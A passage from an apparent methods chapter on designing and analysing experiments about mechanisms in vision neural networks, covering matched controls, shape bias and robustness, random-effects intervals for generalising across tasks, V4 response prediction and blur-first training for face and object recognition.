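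A monkey experiment seemed to contradict these findings. In *Perceptual processing in the ventral visual stream requires area TE* (2018), Eldridge, Matsumoto and colleagues trained macaques to classify images that blended a cat with a dog. Removing TE, an area late in the ventral stream, badly impaired the monkeys when they first saw a new set of images. Removing the rhinal cortex, which includes the perirhinal cortex, did not, so the researchers concluded that perception doesn't require it.

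Bonnen, Eldridge and Davachi (2023) later reanalysed the experiment with the network in *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved*. The network reproduced the average choices of both the three intact monkeys and the three without a rhinal cortex almost exactly (R² values of 0.98 and 0.99). Since intact monkeys did no better than the network, the perirhinal cortex had nothing to add on this task, and the experiment belongs with the 14 that couldn't test the claim.

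The task might also have been too easy because neighbouring blends look almost the same, so a program could succeed by matching a new image to one it had learned. To check this, the researchers tested a simple classifier that used only raw pixels. It fit the monkeys' average choices well (R² = 0.94). On blends of animals absent from its training, its fit fell to 0.05, while the network still reached 0.87 and 0.88 for the two groups of monkeys. However, even the network matched the monkeys' choices on individual images less closely than the monkeys matched one another.

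For artificial networks, researchers can make a similar check by running the comparison system alone before the main experiment. If it already gets nearly everything right, the mechanism cannot improve the score much. If both systems perform at chance, the task is too hard to reveal a difference. For people, viewing time can also affect whether a test reveals a difference. *Algorithmic and architectural constraints on human 3D visual inferences* (Bonnen, Wagner and Yamins, 2024) distinguishes judgements that people can make in under 200 milliseconds, such as classifying an object, from slower ones, such as working out the three-dimensional shape of an unfamiliar object. A test that only flashes images briefly may miss a mechanism that needs more time.

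### Matching the comparison system

A matched control should have as many parameters as the network with the mechanism. A researcher can widen the control's layers or add more of them, but adding layers also makes the control deeper. Most experiments on recurrent connections involve this choice. When no single control can match everything, it helps to run two, one matched for parameters and one for depth, and to credit the mechanism only if the network that has it outperforms both.

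Networks being compared need to match in training as well as parameter count. In another experiment, Burgert and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-50, each with 25.6 million parameters. One had basic training, and the other had a modern recipe with stronger safeguards against overfitting, more varied images and a longer schedule. After the researchers cut the test images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, the basic network kept 28% of its original accuracy and the modern-trained one kept 62%. ConvNeXt, a newer design with 28.6 million parameters and modern training, kept 61%. Anyone who compared ConvNeXt only with the basic ResNet-50 would have credited the design with a benefit that training alone can provide.

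The design may still matter, because EfficientNet, with 30 million parameters, kept only 24%. These networks came from different training procedures, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the design. To test a design, researchers have to train every network the same way, or at least search equally thoroughly for the training that suits each one best.

Two networks can differ in how many distinct images they are trained on, or in how many passes they make through the same images. If a researcher adds an altered copy of every photograph and keeps the number of passes the same, the training set doubles and the network makes twice as many adjustments. One suitable control would be trained on each original photograph twice per pass. Another would be trained with copies altered in a way unrelated to the mechanism, which also controls for variety.

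### Removing, adding and damaging something else

Adding a mechanism tests whether it can help, while removing it tests whether the finished system depends on it. These experiments can give different results, as the work on class-selective units showed. Testing a claim that a mechanism both improves recognition and is necessary for it therefore requires both experiments.

Removal experiments also need a comparison. In the monkey experiment, removing area TE harmed performance, which showed that the task was sensitive to damage in the visual system and that the surgical method could produce a deficit. So an insensitive test can't explain why removing the rhinal cortex left performance unchanged. But this comparison could not show that the task required the perirhinal cortex, and the later analysis suggests that it didn't.

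Another control is to remove something that should be irrelevant. If performance still falls, the procedure itself is causing damage. The study by Burgert and colleagues includes a natural check of this kind. One of its datasets consists of chest X-rays that were already grey, and converting them to grey had no effect. If the control uses randomly chosen units, they should come from the same layer as the units being tested and preferably have similar average activity, since silencing a very active unit disturbs later layers more.

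Nicholson and Prinz applied the same reasoning to an added stage of training. Their networks learned two tasks in succession, which might itself have caused the set size effect. So they trained networks to sort the artificial displays by type and then retrained the last layers to find the target. Accuracy was near perfect, so retraining in stages doesn't produce the effect by itself. In another control, they changed the background from black to white, and the effect remained.

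When researchers compare the effects of removing two cues, they should also remove both equally thoroughly. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue remained after their image changes. Smoothing left 52% of the original score on measures of texture, while shuffling patches left 18% of the score on measures of shape. Shuffling may therefore have done more damage partly because it removed more of the cue it targeted. It also creates artificial borders between patches. The researchers repeated the tests across different kinds of data with a second method for each cue and found similar patterns, which makes such side effects a less likely explanation.

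### Does relying on shape make image classifiers robust?

Image classifiers often fail on noisy or distorted photographs that people recognise easily. A classifier is robust if it stays accurate on such images. According to a well-known claim, networks become more robust when they rely more on the shapes of objects and less on textures such as fur.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, measured this reliance with cue-conflict images. Each combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They counted how often a classifier named the shape or the texture, and defined

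shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture),

which leaves out answers that match neither. On 1,280 of these images, people had a shape bias of 96% and an ordinary ResNet-50 had one of 22%.

To change the network's bias, they used a program to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. The textures no longer indicated the label, but most outlines remained. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. It was less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs (60% against 76%). It was more accurate on images with every type of distortion tested except blur, although it was not trained on any of them.

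A network trained on both stylised and ordinary photographs had a lower error score than the standard network (69.3 compared with 76.7) on a benchmark with 15 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, fog and blur. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the gain in robustness to shape-based representations and suggested the same explanation for robustness in people.

However, their method changed at least two things at once. Stylising the images raised shape bias, but it also made the images much more varied, which might improve robustness whatever cues the network uses. The network trained on both kinds of image also had twice as many images to learn from and started from a network already trained on ImageNet, so the standard network was not a matched control for data or training time.

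One result in the same paper fits the shape explanation poorly. The network trained only on stylised images had a much higher shape bias than the standard network, but it was no better at finding objects in photographs, scoring 70.6 against 70.7. The score rose to 74.0 only when training also included ordinary photographs.

#### Separating shape from stylisation

In *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) raised shape bias without stylising anything. They used a program to turn photographs from 20 ImageNet categories into edge maps, a kind of line drawing with no texture. They then trained 18-layer ResNets on various combinations of edge maps, photographs and painting styles. Each network except the ordinary one trained first on altered images and then on altered and ordinary images together. All of them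 reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs, so differences in accuracy on corrupted images weren't due to some networks being better classifiers overall.

The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias calculated from the formula, and the average accuracy over the 15 kinds of corruption.

| Images used in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
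|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary network, but its accuracy on corrupted images was 2.7 points lower. Of the networks trained on altered images, the one trained on blended images gave the fewest shape answers and had the highest accuracy.

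Four of the rows come close to varying stylisation and shape bias independently. Without stylisation, going from ordinary photographs to edge maps raised shape bias and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. With stylisation, going from blended images to stylised edge maps raised shape bias and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points. Adding stylisation raised accuracy by 14.3 points at the lower level of shape bias and by 9.8 at the higher. The separation isn't perfect, because removing the photograph from the blended images takes away natural texture as well as raising shape bias. But a network can clearly gain shape bias without gaining robustness, and Mummadi and colleagues conclude that shape bias is largely a by-product of stylisation.

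The comparison between edge maps and stylised photographs was not equal. In the second stage of training, the researchers gave stylised photographs full weight but gave edge maps a hundredth of the weight of ordinary photographs, because a higher weight harmed accuracy on clean images. The edge-map network still gave more shape answers. The ordinary network made 100 passes through its data and most of the others made 150. The extra passes could explain part of the others' advantage over the ordinary network, but not the difference between edge maps and stylised photographs. The researchers extended the findings to 200 categories and to other networks, including ResNet-50.

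They also tested whether stylisation had to teach the network new features. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the settings that rescale and shift each layer's activity, using images corrupted in the same way as the test images. Accuracy on images with Gaussian blur rose from 43% to 77%. In a separate run using stylised images, shape answers rose from 63 to 130 out of 400. The ordinary network thus already had useful features for both tasks but gave them little weight. Added training may therefore improve a network without building a new mechanism.

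#### Style changes and noise

In a later study, *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) tried many more ways of changing the training images. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet categories with each of 39 alterations, such as rotation, darkening and simulated weather, and tested the networks on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets had changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and twelve had noise, blur and similar damage.

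Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on the style changes and worse on the noise group. The researchers would have found support for the claim if they had tested only sketches and silhouettes, and the opposite if they had tested only noise. An overall average would also have hidden the split, because 12 of the 17 sets were in the noise group.

The rise for style changes is partly built into the test. One of the five style sets consists of the cue-conflict images that the researchers used to measure shape bias, and an answer on that set counts as correct when it matches the shape. A network that gives more shape answers will therefore score higher on both the shape-bias measure and that style set. Leaving that set out would show how much of the rise remains.

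The comparison with the unaltered baseline is also flawed because each alteration doubled the training set. Rotating images, for instance, raised accuracy on the noise group from 43.0% to 46.3% and on clean images from 89.1% to 93.8%, but extra training might account for some of both gains. Comparisons among the 39 altered networks avoid this problem because those networks had equal amounts of data, but they show only correlations. Darkening an image may affect robustness and shape bias independently, so the fall in the noise group doesn't prove that relying on shape harms a network.

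Stylising images improved robustness to noise in the 2018 and 2021 experiments, but in 2024 a higher shape bias from other sources was correlated with lower robustness to noise. This is still a problem for the original claim, and it is what we would expect if the variety of styles had produced the earlier gains.

#### What shape bias measures

Burgert and colleagues recently questioned the measure. They point out that the texture in cue-conflict images often fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage, and that the texture can contain pieces of outline. People in the 2018 experiment also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

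A classifier's preference between two conflicting cues may not show which one it needs on normal images. When Burgert and colleagues removed cues, the basic ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with weakened texture and 83% with a three-by-three shuffle, which disrupts an image's overall layout. It kept only 28% with a six-by-six shuffle, which also breaks up small parts. People kept 98%, 97% and 76% on the same three tests. These results suggest that the network depended most on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The comparison between texture and shape is less secure than the large difference between the two shuffles, because the removals were not equally thorough.

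Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that a ratio doesn't show how well a network uses either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The bias can also rise simply because a network gets worse at recognising texture. In the experiment by Mummadi and colleagues, stylised photographs tripled the number of shape answers, from 11 to 34, but also cut texture answers from 39 to 2. If texture answers had stayed at 39, the shape bias would have been 47% instead of 94%. The stylised-photograph network had a higher shape bias than the edge-map network but gave fewer shape answers.

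Many of the standard images are also hard to recognise. When Kim and colleagues tested convolutional networks with all thousand ImageNet labels available, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The usual scoring allows only a short list of categories, which raises these figures to 20% and 30% and can count answers that the networks would not have given with all the labels available. People also often disagreed about the textures, with an agreement score of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

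They built a replacement with 6,000 images in 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognise by shape and half by texture. It presents the two cues in separate images and scores each by how high the correct label ranks among all thousand labels. Networks named the shape correctly in 46% of these images and the texture in 63%, and people's agreement rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. A new test of the claim could use separate scores like these to check that training had increased the use of shape. It could also keep the amount of stylisation and training equal across networks, and report results for style changes and noise separately.

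## Deciding from the results whether the effect generalises

The measured effect usually differs in size between settings, and sometimes in sign. Some of this variation is real, and some is measurement error, because each test uses a limited number of images. Using more images reduces only the error, so a test with a hundred thousand images but only two tasks can provide a lot of evidence about those tasks and still very little about a third.

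Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary trial of cat food. A manufacturer wants to know which of two recipes the average cat will eat more of. Every day for 28 days, a tester gives a cat one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening. The average meal is 92.9 grams with the first recipe and 107.2 with the second. If the 56 meals were independent and the recipes equally appealing, a difference this large would arise about 9% of the time, which is weak evidence for the second recipe. But only seven cats took part, each eating eight meals. Eight meals reveal a good deal about one cat's tastes, but the manufacturer wants to know about cats in general. When researchers test a mechanism, the tasks correspond to the cats and the images to the meals.

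### A model of the measured gains

A simple model separates the two kinds of variation:

y_i = μ + u_i + e_i.

Here y_i is the measured gain on task i, meaning the accuracy of the system with the mechanism minus that of the matched control. The term μ is the average true gain over the whole task class, u_i is the true gain on task i minus μ, and e_i is measurement error.

A claim that the mechanism helps on average across the class is a claim about μ. A claim that it helps on every task is stronger, because it requires μ + u_i to be positive for every task in the class. If every u_i were zero, one task with enough images would settle both claims. Otherwise, the average of k measured gains has the variance

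(τ² + σ²) / k,

where τ² is the variance of the u_i and σ² the variance of the e_i. More images per task reduce σ² only, whereas more tasks reduce the whole expression.

The term u_i describes how the gain differs from task to task, not how hard each task is. Taking the gain on each task removes differences in difficulty that affect both systems equally, but the gain itself can still vary. Barr and colleagues show that a model which allows for differences in overall level, but not in the size of the effect, can produce very many false positives.

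### Three intervals from the same results

In this invented example, a mechanism changes accuracy on six tasks by +6, +4, +5, +1, −3 and +5 percentage points, an average of +3. Each task has 1,000 images, and both systems label about 75% of them correctly. The aim is to calculate 95% intervals, which are ranges calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of them would contain the true value.

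Suppose first that the researchers care only about these six tasks. The values of u_i are then part of what they want to average, and only measurement error makes the result uncertain. The standard error, or typical size of the error, for one system's accuracy on one task is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), which is 1.37 points. If the two systems' errors are independent, the standard error of the gain is √2 times as large, or 1.94 points. Averaging over six tasks divides this by √6 and gives 0.79. (In practice, both systems usually see the same images and find many of the same ones hard, which makes the gain more precise.)

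If the six tasks are a sample from a task class, the researchers have to estimate the uncertainty from the spread of the gains. The gains differ from their average by 3, 1, 2, −2, −6 and 2 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 58. Dividing by 5, one less than the number of tasks, gives a variance of 11.6 and a standard deviation of 3.41. The standard error of the average is 3.41 / √6, or 1.39. The multiplier for a 95% interval also rises from 1.96 to 2.57, because six values give only a rough estimate of the spread.

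A prediction for one new task must also allow for that task's own deviation and measurement error, so the standard error becomes 3.41 × √(1 + 1/6), or 3.68.

| Quantity | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain on these six tasks | 3 ± 1.96 × 0.79 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Average gain over the task class | 3 ± 2.57 × 1.39 | −0.6 to 6.6 |
| Measured gain on one new task with 1,000 images | 3 ± 2.57 × 3.68 | −6.5 to 12.5 |

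The researchers can say that the mechanism raised average accuracy on these six tasks, and they can expect the same with new images from the same tasks. They can't yet say whether it helps on average across the class, because the second interval includes both zero and a gain of 6 points. These results also can't be used to predict whether the mechanism will raise or lower accuracy on a particular new task.

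Measurement error accounts for about 3.75 of the variance of 11.6, leaving about 7.85 for real differences between tasks, a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the average and this spread stayed the same, unlimited images on the same six tasks would narrow the second interval only to about 0.1 to 5.9. Spreading the original 6,000 images over 24 tasks, 250 each, would narrow it to about 1.0 to 5.0.

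Adding tasks can make the estimate of μ as precise as needed, but it doesn't reduce how much the true gains vary between tasks. If those gains followed a normal distribution with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.8, the mechanism would lower accuracy on about one task in seven. The second and third intervals also assume a normal distribution, and six tasks are too few to check that assumption.

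### From samples of words to samples of tasks

Psychologists who study language faced this problem with the words they used in experiments. In a typical experiment, people read two types of words, such as nouns and verbs, and researchers compare the response times. Researchers used to treat the people as a sample from a larger population but the words as the whole population. In 1973 Herbert Clark objected that words have idiosyncrasies, as people do, so a difference between twenty nouns and twenty verbs might come from those particular words rather than from a general difference between nouns and verbs. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) trace the idea to Coleman's work in 1964 and add that researchers have to treat most language materials as a sample because nobody could list every possible word and sentence.

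According to Barr and colleagues, Clark's paper led the field to ask for evidence that results extend beyond the words in the experiment. Clark proposed a statistic that allows for variation in people and words together, but many researchers thought it too strict. They adopted a looser convention of analysing the data twice, once with people as the sample and once with words, and requiring a significant result both times. Each analysis leaves out one source of variation, and passing both does not make up for that. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) used simulations to show that the convention could still produce more false positives than the stated rate. Barr and colleagues found that the excess grows as the effect varies more across people and words. They recommend a single model in which the effect can vary across both.

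Brain imaging has the same difficulty with pictures and other stimuli. In the datasets that *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalyses, standardised effects became much smaller once the model treated the stimuli as a sample. This is probably because the experiments used few stimuli, even though they had fairly large numbers of participants. Most researchers would distrust a comparison between two groups of five people, but many accept equally small sets of stimuli.

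Yarkoni extends the argument to tasks and research sites in *The generalizability crisis*. Psychologists routinely model variation between people, but few model variation in the other things they intend to generalise over. Leaving that variation out makes intervals too narrow, as would happen if the first interval in the table were applied to the whole task class. *Concerns About Theorizing, Relevance, Generalizability, and Methodology Across Two Crises* quotes an earlier version of this worry from the psychologist Epstein, who warned during a previous crisis in social psychology that even a replicable result would probably not survive minor changes in the stimuli. The same review describes how Schlenker, writing in that period, accused another critic, Gergen, of "undue pessimism" for arguing that social behaviour changes too much over time for findings to last.

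How much the deviations matter depends on their size, which researchers can only learn by testing several tasks. Psychologists have some reason to expect large ones. *Credibility revolution* gives the example of two standard tests of working memory. In one, people judge whether each item in a sequence matches an earlier one, and in the other they memorise items while doing arithmetic. People's scores on the two are only weakly correlated, so an effect on one test may well not appear on the other.

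#### Replies about the population of tasks

*There is no generalizability crisis* objects that nobody can list every possible test of a concept. This is also a serious problem for the model, because μ is undefined without a population of tasks to average over. A rule for which tasks belong to the class defines a population, but not how much weight each kind of task should have. If the mechanism improves performance on tasks about animals and worsens it on tasks about vehicles, μ depends on the share of tasks that involve animals, and the researchers have to choose and state that share.

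Falsification avoids this problem, since one clear failure refutes the claim that a mechanism helps on every task in a class, whatever the weights. In the invented example, the 95% interval for the task with the 3-point loss alone runs from −6.8 to 0.8. Because this includes zero, the loss isn't a clear failure. More images would help here, because the question is about a single task.

Another objection is that the second and third intervals assume the tasks were chosen at random, which is rarely true. Researchers use familiar benchmarks, or tasks on which they expect the mechanism to work. Psychologists do something similar with stimuli. *The Danger of Testing by Selecting Controlled Subsets* explains that they have limited time with each participant, so they must choose a few items from a larger pool, and that this kind of freedom in study design can lead to false positives.

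The objection is correct, but it doesn't justify using the first interval for a claim about the class. That would assume that untested tasks have the same average gain as the tested ones, which is a stronger assumption than random sampling. If researchers chose tasks that favour the mechanism, the second interval is centred too high. If they deliberately chose very different tasks, it may be too wide. Several tasks built from one collection of images may deviate from the class average in the same way, and so provide less evidence than their number suggests. The best remedy is to list the available tasks that satisfy the rule and draw some at random before running any of them. Where that isn't possible, researchers can explain how they chose the tasks and treat the interval as a rough guide.

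### Predicting the brain's response to unfamiliar images

Neuroscientists use the activity of trained networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images, and they treat good predictions as evidence that the networks resemble the brain. Most of these tests use ordinary objects in natural scenes. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) tested the claimed resemblance on a kind of image that had not been used to fit the models.

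The recordings came from V4, an area in the middle of the ventral visual stream, in three macaques. The monkeys saw 640 grey images of objects such as cars, chairs and faces against natural backgrounds. They also saw synthetic images of abstract curves and textures, which an earlier team had designed to make particular recording sites respond strongly. Ren and Bashivan took 38 networks, left their connections unchanged, and fitted a linear formula for each recording site that predicts its response from the activity of the units in one layer. They fitted the formula to some of the natural images, then tested it on the remaining ones and on the synthetic images. They scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured responses.

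Across the networks, scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 on natural images and from 0.35 to 0.61 on synthetic ones. With ResNet-50, the correlation exceeded 0.6 at 85% of sites for natural images but at only 38% for synthetic ones. When Ren and Bashivan fitted the formula to synthetic images instead, it predicted responses to other synthetic images better but hardly worked on natural ones. So the network's features could support fairly good predictions for either kind of image, but a formula fitted to one kind mostly failed on the other.

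A test on only new natural images would have missed this failure, no matter how many images it used. The study is less informative about unfamiliar images in general, because it tested only one unfamiliar kind and so can't show how much scores would vary among others, such as drawings and X-rays. The synthetic images are also unusual because the earlier team designed them using predictions from AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

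The networks are also a sample, and not a very varied one. Twelve of the 38 are versions of ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which exposes a network to tiny image changes designed to fool it. The five networks with the highest scores on synthetic images all had adversarial training. This is good evidence that it can help a ResNet-50, but much weaker evidence that it would help other designs.

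### Mistakes in comparing settings

#### Significant in one setting but not in another

Ren and Bashivan also compared using the same layer to predict every site with picking the best layer for each site separately. Picking layers separately raised the score on natural images from 0.768 to 0.780, which was significant (p < 0.0001), and on synthetic images from 0.479 to 0.487, which was not (p = 0.28). The gains of 0.012 and 0.008 are nearly the same, but the second is less certain because it varied more from network to network. The non-significant result therefore does not show that the improvement fails to generalise.

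To show that an effect differs between two settings, researchers have to test the difference itself, which is the interaction between mechanism and setting. In the invented example, the gain of 4 points is just significant by itself and the gain of 1 point is not. The gains differ by 3 points, with a standard error of √(1.94² + 1.94²), or 2.74. The 95% interval for this difference runs from −2.4 to 8.4, so the results don't show that the mechanism works better on the first task.

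The researchers test all six tasks at once by dividing the sum of the gains' squared differences from their average, 58, by the variance of the measurement error, 3.75, which gives 15.5. If the true gains were all equal, this number would be about 5 on average and would reach 15.5 less than 1% of the time. The gains therefore differ across the six tasks, although the test doesn't identify which tasks are responsible. It is also more reliable than comparing only the largest and smallest gains, since noise tends to make those look different even when the true gains are equal.

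A non-significant result doesn't establish that an effect is absent. Among 33 of the networks, accuracy on ImageNet did not correlate significantly with scores on synthetic images (p = 0.07). With 33 networks, that p-value corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. The 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 0.6, so the result is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

#### Floor and ceiling effects

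If both systems are nearly perfect or guessing on a task, their scores can't differ much. Gains are also hard to compare across tasks when accuracy on one is already high. Suppose a mechanism raises accuracy from 70% to 80% on one task and from 98% to 99% on another. The gain falls from 10 points to 1, but the mechanism removes a third of the errors on the first task and half of them on the second. Whether the effect is weaker on the second task depends on the measure, so researchers should choose a measure in advance and report both systems' accuracies along with the gain.

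In the V4 study, many networks predicted responses to natural images nearly as well as the recordings allow. At many sites, the first layer of ResNet-50 did almost as well as the best layer. A researcher with only those images could reasonably have concluded that simple early features explain the responses. But later layers often predicted responses to synthetic images much better than the first layer did, which suggests that an explanation meant to cover both kinds of image needs more complex features.

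#### Variation between training runs

Training usually starts from random connection strengths and presents the images in random order, so two networks with the same design can end up with different accuracies. If researchers train one network with the mechanism and one without, part of the gain may be luck. Testing that pair on more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because a lucky network may do well on all of them. The luck then raises every y_i, which raises the estimate of μ. Researchers can address this by training several pairs from different random starts and treating the pairs, like the tasks, as a sample.

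Error bars don't always include this variation. Those in Ren and Bashivan's V4 study show how much the scores changed when the analysis was repeated five times on the same networks. Ren and Bashivan also found that Momentum Contrast, a way of training without labels, improved ResNet-50's score on synthetic images but not on natural ones. They then trained an 18-layer and a 101-layer network with this method, and the score on synthetic images improved in both. These results make luck in a single training run a less likely explanation for the original improvement.

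#### Averages that hide opposite signs

If a mechanism adds 6 points on half the tasks and subtracts 6 on the other half, the average gain is zero, even though the mechanism affects every task. Shape bias, for example, was associated with better results on style changes and worse results on noise. Plotting each task's gain with its interval shows such a pattern.

A single correlation coefficient also can't describe a relationship that rises and then falls. In the V4 study, the networks' resistance to adversarial changes had no significant correlation with their scores on synthetic images, even though the five best networks all had adversarial training. One possible reason is that predictions were best when training used image changes of intermediate size, and worse with smaller or larger ones.

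When the signs differ, researchers can look for a property that separates the tasks, such as whether the images are noisy, and add it to the model:

y_i = μ + βx_i + u_i + e_i.

Here x_i is 1 for noisy images and 0 for clean ones, so μ is now the average gain on clean images and β is how much the average gain changes when images are noisy. If the property accounts for much of the variation, the remaining deviations shrink and predictions for new tasks become more precise. With only six tasks, though, someone who tries enough properties will find one that happens to separate the failure from the successes. A property chosen after seeing the results therefore needs a test on new tasks, some with the property and some without it.

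## Example: training on blurred images first helps with faces but not with objects

Newborn babies have very blurred vision. Their acuity is about 20/400, which means they see something 20 feet away as well as an adult sees it from 400 feet, and it takes most of the first year to approach the adult level. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (2018), Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues proposed that this early blur is useful. Without fine detail, the visual system would learn to combine information over large areas of the image, which it later needs for recognising faces. They tested the idea on a network that learned faces, and other researchers then tried the same training on objects.

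### The cataract patients and the face network

The hypothesis came from children born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye. Some of them received artificial lenses at 2 to 12 months old and still had trouble with faces many years later, as Jang and Tong (2021) describe in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear*. They could notice a change to a single facial feature but had great difficulty noticing a change in how the features were arranged. The usual explanation is that children need to see faces during a critical period early in life. Vogelsang and colleagues suggested instead that these children had missed a period of blurry vision, because after treatment they saw far more sharply than a newborn does.

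Researchers can't easily settle this by studying patients, because a child who sees nothing for several months misses seeing both faces and blurred images. With a network, they can show faces from the start and vary only the blur. They usually apply Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in and around it. σ, measured in pixels, sets how wide an area the average covers.

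*Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima* (Katzhendler and Weinshall, 2019) repeated the 2018 experiment with its four training sequences. Each version of AlexNet made 500 passes through the same photographs of faces. One network saw only clear images, and another saw only blurred ones (σ = 4). A third saw blurred images for 250 passes and then clear ones, and the fourth saw clear images first and then blurred ones. The researchers tested all four on faces with blur from σ = 0 to σ = 4, and the network that went from blurred to clear did best on average across these levels. Vogelsang and colleagues had also found that starting with blur gave a network filters that combine information over larger areas.

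However, the network trained only on clear images did better on clear faces. The advantage of starting with blur came entirely from the blurred test images, which the clear-trained network had not been trained on. To find out whether the order mattered, Katzhendler and Weinshall trained a fifth network on a mixture of blurred and clear images throughout, with the same number of training steps. It outperformed the blurred-to-clear network at every level of blur. In another test, a network trained for 250 passes on blurred images and then 500 on the mixture did worse than one trained only for the 500 passes on the mixture.

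They also questioned why a test of mature vision should use blurred faces. If the blur stands for distance, a smaller image is more realistic. When they shrank the faces instead, the network trained on clear images performed best at every size. Its features were also more useful for recognising new faces, indoor scenes and flowers, so the larger filters did not bring the wider benefit the hypothesis predicts.

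These controls separate the effect of including blurred faces in training from the effect of presenting them first, which the original comparison confounded. Including blurred faces at some stage did make a network robust to blur, but training on them first gave worse results on these tests than training on them throughout.

### The same training with objects

Jang and Tong tested whether the benefit extends to objects. They trained one AlexNet to name 395 celebrities and another to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, using greyscale images for both. Each network trained in five stages, with the blur (σ) falling from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and 0. A stage lasted 100 passes for faces and 10 for objects, because ImageNet has about ten times as many photographs per category. Each network therefore trained on roughly 12,000 images per category in each stage, counting repeats. Two control networks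 trained for just as long on clear images only.

For comparison, 20 people did a face task and another 20 did an object task. They saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 10 celebrities or 16 kinds of object. Networks trained on clear images were about as accurate as people when the test images were clear, but fell behind with even modest blur. At a blur of σ = 12, people still identified more than half of the faces, while the network's accuracy was close to chance.

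Training that moved from blurred to clear images brought the face network close to human accuracy. It improved recognition even at σ = 12 and σ = 16, which is stronger blur than the network had seen in training. The object network did only slightly better than its control, and both were far less accurate than people.

Jang and Tong also tested the networks after every stage. After training at σ = 8, the face network recognised strongly blurred faces but not clear ones. After the next stage, at σ = 4, it did well at every blur level, including on clear faces, which it had not yet trained on. The remaining stages only slightly reduced its accuracy on the most blurred faces.

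After the first stage, the object network was right 19.2% of the time at σ = 8. Guessing would give 0.1%, so the blurred photographs contained usable information. But after the stage at σ = 4, its accuracy at σ = 8 fell to 0.37%. It lost accuracy on earlier levels of blur in the same way at each later stage, and by the end it performed much like its control. The pattern was the same when an answer counted as right if the correct label was anywhere in the network's top five.

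### Rival explanations for the difference

The two networks differed in more than whether they were trained on faces or objects, so Jang and Tong tested several other explanations. One was that AlexNet might have been too small to learn about sharper objects without forgetting the blurred ones. They tested this with VGG-19, a deeper network with more capacity, and got essentially the same results for both faces and objects.

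The photographs of objects also had more fine detail than those of faces, which might have drawn the network away from coarse features. Researchers measure detail by spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles that fit across an image. Jang and Tong adjusted the object photographs so that their average strength at each frequency matched the faces, but the network still lost its robustness. They then removed all detail finer than 32 cycles per image in one version and 16 in another. With the 16-cycle limit, the network coped with slight blur, but it still did badly at σ = 4 and σ = 8 and became less accurate on clear images.

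The level of the categories might also have explained the difference, since telling two celebrities apart is a finer distinction than telling a dog from a teapot. Jang and Tong trained networks to distinguish 116 breeds of dog, 52 species of bird, or animate from inanimate things. None of these networks stayed robust to blur. The dog network did slightly better at σ = 2, but again lost some accuracy on clear images.

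The dog network also helps test whether the object network lost its robustness because it had more training. Matching the number of images per category gave the object network about 12 million images in each stage, compared with 4.6 million for the face network, so it had more opportunity to overwrite what it had learned. But the dog network also lost its robustness, and on the same schedule of 10 passes it would have seen only about 1.4 million images in each stage.

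Jang and Tong's explanation is that blurred faces already contain most of the information a network needs to recognise them. Faces differ partly in their three-dimensional shape, which produces gradual changes in shading that survive blur. By σ = 4, the face network was nearly perfect on its training images and had little left to learn. The object network kept improving as each stage revealed finer detail, and learning to use that detail presumably overwrote the connections that had handled blur.

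Measurements inside the networks fit this explanation. The researchers showed the networks striped patterns and recorded which stripe width each unit responded to most. In the face network, these widths barely changed after the second stage and were still coarser than in its control. In the object network, they became finer in all five convolutional layers, and the first-layer filters shrank until they were no larger than the control's.

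The explanation implies that a network should stay robust on any task it can nearly master from blurred images, even one without faces, and should lose its robustness on a face task that requires fine detail. Testing either prediction would show whether robustness depends on whether the images show faces or objects, or on whether the task requires fine detail.

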